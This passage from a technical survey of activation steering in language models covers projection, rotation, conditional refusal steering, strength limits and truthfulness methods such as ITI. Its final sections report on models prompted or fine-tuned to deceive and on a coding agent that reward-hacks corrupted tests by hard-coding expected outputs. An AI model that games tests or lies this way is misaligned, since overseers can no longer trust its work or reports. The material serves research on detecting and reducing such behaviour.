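$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (\mu_- \cdot d)\,d + \alpha\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

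Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives every hidden state the readout of the average false statement. Setting it to 1 gives the readout of the average true statement, which in the example is −1.8 + 5 = 3.2, the level in the table. This version suits an operator who wants the same amount of the concept on every prompt. However, it also erases real differences between statements, which removes some of the information the model needs if it has to judge whether a statement is true.

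Fixing the readout does not completely fix the behaviour. When Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in Llama 3 8B, the type of prompt still affected refusal somewhat at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, and its effect nearly disappeared only at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. The correction did prevent a serious failure in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, where projecting out alone produced nonsense but the affine version produced coherent text.

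### Rotating the hidden state

Addition changes both the angle and the length of the hidden state. In the table, adding 3 units raises the cosine with the truthful direction from 0.89 to 0.98 but more than doubles the length. Rotation to the same cosine keeps the length at 2.24, so the readout can hardly rise, and most of the change comes from shrinking the remainder from 1 to 0.44.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue for rotation on the grounds that recent models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward block. These blocks therefore respond to its direction and not to its length. Their method picks a fixed plane containing the concept direction and a second axis. If the hidden state has coordinates $(c_1, c_2)$ in that plane, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ changes them to

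$$(c_1 \cos\theta - c_2 \sin\theta,\;\; c_1 \sin\theta + c_2 \cos\theta)$$

and leaves everything at right angles to the plane alone. The sum of the squared coordinates stays the same, which is the core of the proof in *Selective Steering* (2026) that such a rotation preserves length. Addition can turn a hidden state only part of the way toward the direction or its opposite, whereas a rotation can go all the way round the plane.

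Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, applied a related method to truthfulness. A linear probe first classifies each hidden state as truthful or untruthful, and the method leaves the truthful ones unchanged. It reflects an untruthful one across the probe's boundary. If the probe's weights point along $d$, the false state (0, −2) becomes

$$h - 2(h \cdot d)\,d = (1.92,\; 0.56),$$

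so its readout goes from −1.6 to 1.6 and its length stays at 2. A small neural network then predicts how far to rotate the hidden state within the plane that contains it and its reflection. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 29.6% to 51.8%. Reflection alone reached only 30.1%, so moving a hidden state to the correct side of a probe's boundary was not enough. The method requires training a probe and a network for each edited layer, which makes it less simple than a difference of means.

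*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested whether steering should keep the length of hidden states fixed. The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on hidden states scaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the originals, while probes trained only on the length performed close to chance. These concepts therefore seem to lie almost entirely in the angle, as advocates of rotation assume.

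However, keeping the length fixed damaged fluency when the rotation was large, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. At a target cosine of 0.7, letting the hidden state grow by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly rotated vector of fixed length has too little room for other information, as the example's shrinking remainder shows. Length also matters because later layers add their contributions to the hidden state without rescaling it, so those contributions are relatively smaller when the vector is longer.

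Aparin and Gaintseva also tested renormalisation with ordinary addition. They added a fixed vector and then restored the activation's original length, but the results were very similar to those of addition alone. They steered at only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through, so the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers.

A fixed target cosine also forces a large rotation on tokens unrelated to the concept. To avoid this, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales each token's target by how strongly its hidden state already aligns with the direction or its opposite.

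### Steering only when a condition holds

The operations so far apply to every request, including those that need no correction. Conditional steering adds a test. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a behaviour vector $v$ that changes the answer and a condition vector $c$ that identifies the kind of prompt. The rule is

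$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $s(h)$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its own projection onto $c$. That similarity equals the size of the cosine between $h$ and $c$, without its sign. For $h$ = (2, 1) and $c$ = (0, 1) it is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 would trigger steering and a threshold of 0.5 would not. In practice, they also pass the projection through a squashing function to make the test more predictable.

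To steer only on harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 of them across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and took the first principal component as the condition vector. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. The last choice is needed because harmful prompts can be less similar to the vector than harmless ones are. For Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the search led them to steer when similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The test and the steering can happen at different layers, and once a prompt meets the condition, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

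The test can miss a prompt that needs steering or fire on one that doesn't. The threshold trades one error against the other. Lee, Padhi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

Suppose a toxicity condition catches 90 of 100 toxic prompts and also fires on 5 of 100 harmless ones. Its F1 score is 180/195, or 0.92. But if only 1% of real requests are toxic, then 10,000 requests will produce 90 hits and 495 false alarms, so about 85% of the steered requests will be harmless. A threshold chosen on balanced data may therefore be too loose for ordinary use, especially if the steering is strong.

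Their experiments showed that a condition could raise refusals of harmful prompts with little effect on harmless ones. But a condition can fail on unfamiliar material. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that their condition triggered steering too often on prompts about social bias, which closely resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration. A condition vector therefore needs the same checks on new material as the direction it controls.

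Several conditions can share one behaviour vector. For example, an operator could steer away from toxicity when a prompt matches either a "hate speech" condition or a "harassment" condition, each with its own threshold. The operator can also reverse the threshold comparison to steer every prompt outside a category instead.

### Layer, tokens and attention heads

Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, and sometimes works at only a few of them. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested every second layer and consistently found one that worked best in each model: layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B, all between a third and a half of the way through the model. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect. Marshall and colleagues likewise report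 that steering at a badly chosen layer either has no effect or makes the model produce nonsense.

No formula predicts the best layer, so researchers search for it. Siu and colleagues try every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for addition, every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. In a 32-layer model, that is about 60 combinations. They keep the combination that does best on validation examples, so the final score has to be measured on different examples.

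The number of layers to change depends partly on the operation. Addition usually acts at one layer, because the added vector stays in the residual stream. Later layers can more easily undo the effect of projecting a direction out. If the projection removes a toxicity direction at layer 12, layer 13 may write along it again using other information. The version Siu and colleagues tested therefore projects the direction out at the input of every layer and from the output of every attention and feed-forward block. Their version of Zou and colleagues' LAT method adds a separate vector at each selected layer, so the effects accumulate.

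Methods also differ in which tokens they change. Some steer every token, including those of the answer as the model writes them. Others steer only the tokens after the user's instruction, or only the last token of the prompt. A change confined to the prompt can still influence the answer, because later tokens attend to the altered positions, but its influence may fade over a long answer. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that steering fewer tokens produces narrower side effects and a weaker shift. The choice of tokens also affects truthfulness scores, because the reference answers in a multiple-choice test are already written, while in free generation each steered token influences the ones that follow.

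Finally, the operator can change the whole residual stream or only some of the components that write to it. Li and colleagues steered selected attention heads, which limited the change to parts of the model where a probe could detect truth. Steering the residual stream is simpler, but it affects everything later layers read, including information unrelated to the concept.

### Measuring strength

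The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length of the hidden states it is applied to. Vu and Nguyen show that this length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so the same addition can greatly change the hidden state at an early layer and barely affect it at a late one. If the typical length is 10 at one layer and 100 at another, adding 5 units amounts to a 50% change at the first and a 5% change at the second. Stating strength as a share of the typical length, as Jayabahu did, makes layers and models easier to compare.

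The effect of a given strength also depends on the length of the vector. Some researchers rescale the vector to length 1, while others leave the difference of means as it is. In the example, the difference of means is (3, 4), so a strength of 1 moves the hidden state 5 units. With the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), the same strength moves it 1 unit. Readers therefore need to know which convention each paper follows before comparing strengths.

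A single typical length per layer is a reasonable reference if the hidden states in that layer have similar lengths. Pham and Nguyen found that they do in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Aparin and Gaintseva found much more variation in Gemma, so a fixed addition is a much larger relative change for some inputs than for others. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of the prompt has an unusual length, so averages should probably exclude it.

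### How the answer responds

As shown earlier, steering by addition at the last layer changes the log-odds between two answers in exact proportion to the steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues found approximately the same relation when steering at a middle layer. They asked models whether they would make statements typical of a certain persona, such as a narcissist. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general increase in "Yes" answers could not explain the results.

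If the log-odds rise linearly with steering strength, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving the truthful answer are −1 without steering and rise by 1 for each unit of strength. The probabilities at strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The first two units each add 0.23, and the third adds only 0.15 as the probability nears 1. If the log-odds start at −4, the same three units only raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.27. Weak steering can therefore seem useless on questions the model rarely answers truthfully, even when it shifts the log-odds as much as it does on other questions.

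The prompt shifts the curve. Bigelow and colleagues placed up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt and found that

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + gN^{k}$$

fitted the average results well. Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to each model and persona, with $k$ below 1. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering and examples simply add up in log-odds, so the same strength can have little effect after one prompt and decide the answer after another. By the same arithmetic, a conversation full of falsehoods would need stronger steering to reach a given level of truthfulness, though these experiments did not test that.

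The formula describes averages over many prompts and holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, that range was about −3 to 3 for three of the personas and half as wide for the other two. Outside it, the probability departed from the curve and drifted toward 0.5, the level expected from guessing. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

### The cost of strength

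Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the cost of steering in a simplified language model that had learned its training data perfectly. They measured cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For a small strength $\alpha$, it rises by approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx k\alpha^2,$$

where the constant $k$ depends on how unevenly the steering vector affects the possible next tokens. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. If one unit of strength raised cross-entropy by 0.01 and the rule held up to strength 4, the truthful answer from the previous example would have these costs:

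| Strength | Probability of truthful answer | Gain from last unit | Rise in cross-entropy | Cost of last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The fourth unit of steering strength does seven times as much damage as the first and brings less than a third of the gain. These figures are invented, but tests on eleven real models, covering twelve concepts including lying and sycophancy, showed the same general pattern. In every model, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. The share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.

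According to the same analysis, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt at extreme strengths. Each later layer rescales its input, so its contribution stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing until it dominates the final hidden state. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for the "lying" vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". At intermediate strengths, most tokens become more likely as the strength increases, then peak and decline as a few tokens take most of the probability. The strength at which a token peaks varies by prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts.

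### Recognising and limiting excessive strength

The clearest sign of excessive strength is broken text, such as a few repeated words or punctuation marks. This happens partly because addition can move activations into regions they never occupy when the model processes ordinary text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes addition as treating every region of the space as equally valid.

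A rise in perplexity can reveal the problem before anyone reads the answers. Pham and Nguyen increased the strength of Li and colleagues' attention-head steering beyond its recommended value of 15. In Llama 2 7B Chat, perplexity rose from 13.7 without steering to 14.2 at strength 15 and 133.7 at strength 50. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 12.0 to 17.1 and 4,303 at the same strengths.

In a multiple-choice test the model writes nothing, so the damage shows up as lost accuracy, which is easy to miss if only corrected answers are counted. At strength 15, steering corrected 6.4% of Llama 2's answers on TruthfulQA and changed 2.2% from right to wrong. At strength 200, it corrected 14.2% but changed 20.1% from right to wrong, leaving the model less accurate than it was without steering.

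Blanket refusal is harder to notice because the text stays fluent. Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward refusal, partly because earlier work had shown that it makes models refuse every prompt. Evaluators need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones to detect blanket refusal, much as they need to score informativeness to catch a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

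A common safeguard limits how far steering may change the model on ordinary prompts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, $p$, and after it, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without steering is zero when the two are identical. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.12. Siu and colleagues follow Arditi and colleagues in discarding any combination of layer and strength with an average divergence above 0.1 on general instructions, then choose the most effective of the rest. Without this limit, steering was often more effective, but its side effects frequently more than doubled.

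This check has to use prompts on which the model's behavior should not change, because a large divergence on the target prompts may simply mean that steering is working. The limit applies to an average, so it can miss a few badly affected prompts among many unaffected ones. It also covers only the first token of the answer, so it can miss a reply that starts normally and then becomes incoherent.

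*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives a maximum strength from the chosen limit instead of searching for one. Let $a$ be the length of the change in the logits per unit of strength, and let $L$ bound how sharply the logits' response curves. Then

$$\text{KL} \le \tfrac{1}{4}a^2\alpha^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}La\,\alpha^3 + \tfrac{1}{16}L^2\alpha^4.$$

For small strengths the first term dominates, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ allows a strength of about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 2$, that is about 0.32. The bound covers the worst case, so it can be much stricter than necessary. For example, raising every logit by the same amount increases $a$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

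Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output degenerates and ruling out everything beyond it. They then search the remaining range for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. For truthfulness, the search should score informativeness as well as truth.

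## Steering toward truthful answers and honest conduct

Much of the work on steering toward truth builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), published by Li and colleagues in 2023. ITI doubled one model's score on TruthfulQA. A score can rise because the model becomes more honest, meaning that it stops asserting things it represents as false, but it can also rise without any gain in honesty if the model recalls facts it used to get wrong or declines more questions.

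### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Li and colleagues started from the observation that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's answers. This suggested that the activations contained information missing from the answers, and that shifting the activations in the truthful direction might add it to them.

*Inference-Time Intervention* trained a linear probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) to tell true answers from false ones, using the head's output at the last token of the question and answer. The probes were trained on four fifths of the labelled pairs and tested on the rest. Probes on many heads did no better than guessing, but the best, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. One probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so a single head carried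 nearly as much usable information as the whole set. A second probe on the same head, forced to be at right angles to the first, also beat guessing, which suggests that the head represents truth along more than one direction.

ITI changes only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. In each, it adds a multiple of a unit direction $\theta$, normally the difference of means between true and false answers. Leaving out the feed-forward block, the update at layer $\ell$ is

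$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \sum_{k} Q_\ell^k\left(z_\ell^k + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^k\,\theta_\ell^k\right).$$

Here $z_\ell^k$ is the output of head $k$, the matrix $Q_\ell^k$ maps it back to the residual stream, $\sigma_\ell^k$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along $\theta_\ell^k$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. For the other heads, $\theta$ is zero. The change applies to every token the model generates.

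The recommended strength is $\alpha = 15$, a shift of 15 standard deviations. If a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along the truthful direction, the shift is 3 units, as in the earlier example of addition. This moves the activations far outside their usual range, but each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream.

Because the shift is the same for every prompt, the terms containing $\theta$ add up to one constant vector per layer:

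$$b_\ell = \alpha \sum_k Q_\ell^k\left(\sigma_\ell^k\,\theta_\ell^k\right).$$

An operator can store this vector as a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output anyway, so the steered model runs as fast as the original. Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 7B chat model edited this way. However, the edit is permanent, so the operator can no longer adjust the steering strength for each request.

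### ITI's results on TruthfulQA

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, where ITI raised the combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract calls this figure "truthfulness", but truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%, or about 33 more correct answers out of 817.

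Li and colleagues tested ITI on Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, by computing directions on one half of the benchmark and testing them on the other. They also compared ITI with other methods on the original LLaMA-7B, giving each method only 5% of the questions because no more examples would fit in a prompt. The informativeness values in the table are approximate because they are the combined score divided by the truthfulness score.

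| Model and method | Combined score | Truthful | Informative (implied) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
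| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |

In the paper that introduced ITI, a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the question, beat ITI on the same data by 6 points on the combined score and almost 7 on multiple choice. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the combined score by another 1.9 points but did not improve multiple choice. Steering therefore worked better as a supplement to a good prompt than as a replacement for one. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because truthfulness levelled off early as the training set grew.

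The scores came from the automatic judge that Lin and colleagues trained. Li and colleagues also rated LLaMA-7B's answers themselves, without knowing which were steered. The judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured either method.

### Directions, heads and strength

To check whether the choice of direction mattered, Li and colleagues also steered LLaMA-7B along random directions, tuning the strength separately for each kind of direction. The combined score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 33.4% with contrast-consistent search, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark later found the same advantage of the difference of means over probe weights.

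The random control is weak because it barely disturbed the model. At its best strength, random steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on web text by a KL divergence of only 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the difference of means. The control therefore cannot show what an equally large disturbance in an irrelevant direction would have done.

Restricting the change to a few heads also helped. Steering every head gave a combined score of at most 35.4%. Steering individually selected entries of the activations, wherever they occurred, made 55.3% of answers truthful, but so many were uninformative that the combined score was only 39.2%. The KL divergence rose to 1.95.

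As the strength increased, the model answered more questions with "I have no comment", so the combined score rose and then fell. Li and colleagues leave the choice of strength to the operator, who can use a higher one where false answers are especially harmful. The training data may contribute to the abstentions. TruthfulQA's reference answer to some questions is "I have no comment", so a direction pointing toward the average true answer will partly point toward abstention.

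### Transfer to other question sets

Directions computed from a benchmark of misconceptions might help only with misconceptions. To test this, Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA directions and settings, unchanged, to three other datasets:

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 35.7 | 40.2 |

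All three scores are multiple-choice accuracies, so abstaining could not have raised them. For the first two datasets, the model had to rank the correct answer above a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, so on Natural Questions ITI raised the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The MMLU gain is more persuasive because guessing among its four options would score only 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that this gain is probably due in part to MMLU's question format, which resembles TruthfulQA's.

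### Reading truth and controlling it

Zou and colleagues approached TruthfulQA in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, they only read the model. They computed a truthfulness direction from other data, measured how far each candidate answer extended along it, and picked the one with the highest readout. In the second, they changed the model's hidden states and let it rank the answers by probability as usual. Both sets of results are multiple-choice accuracies for LLaMA-2-Chat:

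| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Asking the model how truthful each answer is | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| Reading the direction | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 | 65.9–69.8 |
| Steering with a fixed vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | – |
| Steering with a contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 | – |
| Trained adapters | 42.3 | 47.5 | – |

The ranges for reading cover three sources of example texts, none taken from TruthfulQA's test questions. One source was a handful of question-and-answer pairs that the 13B model wrote. Reading grades existing answers, so the 69.8% for the largest model does not mean that steering could make it answer that well.

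A fixed vector, the kind of steering closest to ITI, gained only 3.1 points in the 7B model and 6.5 in the 13B model. The contrast vector gained far more, but it is computed separately for each input. Zou and colleagues run the model once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", subtract one set of hidden states from the other, and add the result while the model processes the original input. They repeat this layer by layer, because a change at an early layer alters the later ones. The whole procedure takes more than three times the usual computation. The trained adapters are small added weight matrices that imitate this effect with less computation, so that method is a form of fine-tuning.

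Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful did not improve its standard accuracy. The contrast vector seems to draw on how the model represents this instruction, even though the instruction has little effect as a prompt.

They conclude from the gap between reading the models' hidden states and standard scoring that the models often know the truth and answer dishonestly, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Standard scoring selects the most probable continuation, and a popular myth can be a likely piece of text even if the model doesn't represent it as true. The gap also shrinks when the question changes. The 70B model's score rose from 29.9% to 59.2% when it was asked to rate each answer's truthfulness, without any access to its hidden states. Much of its apparent dishonesty on this test may therefore come from how the test elicits answers.

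For honesty itself, they used the direction from the honest and dishonest personas described earlier. It distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. Subtracting it made a model say the world's highest mountain was in the United States, and adding it made a model prompted to lie give the correct answer. Zou and colleagues say this worked in every case they tried, but they describe it as a simple experiment and give no success rate.

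In another example, a model plays a student who got a D− and could lie about it to a teacher. The model reported the D−, but when it named the grade, it gave D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%. With probabilities this close, a small push either way could decide which grade the model writes. The paper's lie detector, which reads the same kind of direction, also responded when the model merely discussed lying, so it tracks something broader than the act of lying.

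### Keeping and removing directions

Spectral Editing of Activations, a method from 2024, uses projection to steer a model toward truthful answers. It compares the model's ordinary hidden states with those from truthful and false demonstrations, then finds the directions that vary most closely with each set. To find them, it uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by importance. While the model runs, the method keeps the parts of the hidden state associated with the truthful demonstrations, removes those associated with the false ones, and rescales the result.

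In the two-dimensional example, suppose the false demonstrations vary mainly along (0.8, −0.6). Projecting that direction out of (2, 1) leaves (1.2, 1.6). Rescaling this to the original length of 2.24 gives (1.34, 1.79), and the truthful readout rises from 2 to 2.24. The size of the change depends on the original hidden state, because the method removes part of that state instead of adding a fixed vector.

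This makes the edit gentler than a large fixed shift but also more limited, because a projection treats a direction and its opposite alike. If a hidden state has a readout of −1.6 along the truthful direction, a projection that keeps that direction also keeps the negative value. The method therefore works better when falsehoods have their own directions than when they are the negative end of a truth direction. Projecting out the truth direction would be a mistake in either case, because it would remove the model's information about which answers are true.

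### Steering with controls in 2026

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with better controls. They computed a correctness direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered free-form answers to the remaining 617. They varied the strength from −5 to +5, where each unit was 5% of the typical length of a hidden state. For comparison, they also steered along a random direction and along one at right angles to the correctness direction.

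Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56% of questions wrong. Steering at strength −5 raised this to 61%, and steering at +5 lowered it to 52%. The headline effect of 9.1 points is the difference between the two steered results. An operator who wants truthful answers gets only the drop from 56% to 52%, or roughly 25 fewer wrong answers out of 617.

For all six models, the table shows the fall in the error rate between strengths −5 and +5, in percentage points.

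| Model | Errors without steering | Correctness direction | Random direction | Right-angled direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The correctness direction beat both controls in every model, which is good evidence that the direction matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of nearly 3 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent, so Gemma's 2.8-point improvement could easily be noise. Cho and colleagues report a specific effect of 7.3 points for Gemma, but most of this comes from the orthogonal control making Gemma's answers worse.

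The scoring is another weakness. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, a rule that can misjudge a paraphrase. In a separate test on 300 free-form answers, this rule agreed poorly with a language model's grades. Cho and colleagues therefore declined to report how well their probe detected errors in free-form text, but they still used the rule for the steering results.

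They also found that directions learned from TruthfulQA alone generalized poorly. On science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, the AUROC averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC considerably in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They did not test whether steering generalizes, so ITI's modest gains outside TruthfulQA remain the more direct evidence on that question.

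### Correct reasoning

Knowing that an answer is wrong does not always help to find the right one. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 still allows a solution. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out its search, including where it backtracks.

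By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered along directions from probe weights, differences of means and direct optimisation, at many positions and in many parts of the model, but none consistently helped. On 256 puzzles, the best settings corrected five answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 attention heads with probe weights corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

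The result from such a small model may not hold for larger ones, but it could, because a fixed vector can't indicate which two numbers to combine. Every successful search is "on the right track", but the next correct step differs from puzzle to puzzle. Steering is more likely to work on a factual question if the model has already learned the correct answer and steering only has to make it favour that answer over a myth.

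### Models instructed or trained to deceive

Honesty steering has had some of its largest effects on models with a reason to lie. In 2026 experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, researchers computed an honesty direction from the model's replies to 50 scenarios, each run with both an honest and a malicious system prompt. They steered a token only when its activation fell on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary. One version moved these activations to a fixed honest level. Another reflected them across the boundary, so activations near it moved only slightly.

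The MASK benchmark compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts. The honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed level and to 75.5% with reflection. But the fixed level made ordinary answers much worse, and a judge preferred them to the unsteered model's answers only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. With reflection, the judge preferred the steered answers about 42% of the time, so reflection is more useful despite its smaller gain in honesty.

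The same direction also made the model more honest after further training had made it misaligned. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered its MASK score to 46.2%, and steering raised it to between 74.6% and 79.4%. Steering also reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, but the model still gave bad answers on other matters.

A second line of work shows how such experiments can fail. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies almost perfectly. When the questions were paraphrased by machine translation or rewording, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the direction depended heavily on the original wording. Probes could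 also distinguish two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. Apparently, any fine-tuning changes the activations in ways that a careless researcher could mistake for dishonesty.

Zolfaghari then steered the honest copies along the dishonesty direction, using vectors one or two times as long as a typical hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the share of wrong answers from 53% to 80%, and subtracting the same amount raised it to 78%. If the direction truly represented honesty, adding and subtracting it should not both make answers worse. Most of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected from this model were repetitive nonsense, but the automatic scoring still classed them as correct or incorrect. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether the direction affects honesty.

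### Reward hacking and lying

Honest conduct also covers what a model does when it cannot complete a task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) studied reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B, working as a coding agent. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The programming tasks had deliberately corrupted tests that no correct program could pass. The agent could cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, or submit an honest solution that failed.

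Their main direction contrasts the model's reasoning when it decides to cheat with its reasoning when it decides not to. They applied it by addition and by capping, which changes a hidden state only if its readout exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; h \cdot v - \tau)\,v.$$

If the state is (2, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the limit is 1, the readout is 2. This is one unit over the limit, so capping subtracts the direction once and leaves (1.4, 0.2). A state with a readout of 0.5 would not change. Capping suits this problem because the readout tends to spike shortly before the model cheats.

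Meek and colleagues ran each method 60 times on the corrupted tasks and 60 times on the original, solvable ones:

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Subtracting 4 units | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

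The optimised vector was trained to make sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely. The differences in the last column are within the range expected by chance for 60 runs, so there is no sign that these settings damaged the agent's coding ability.

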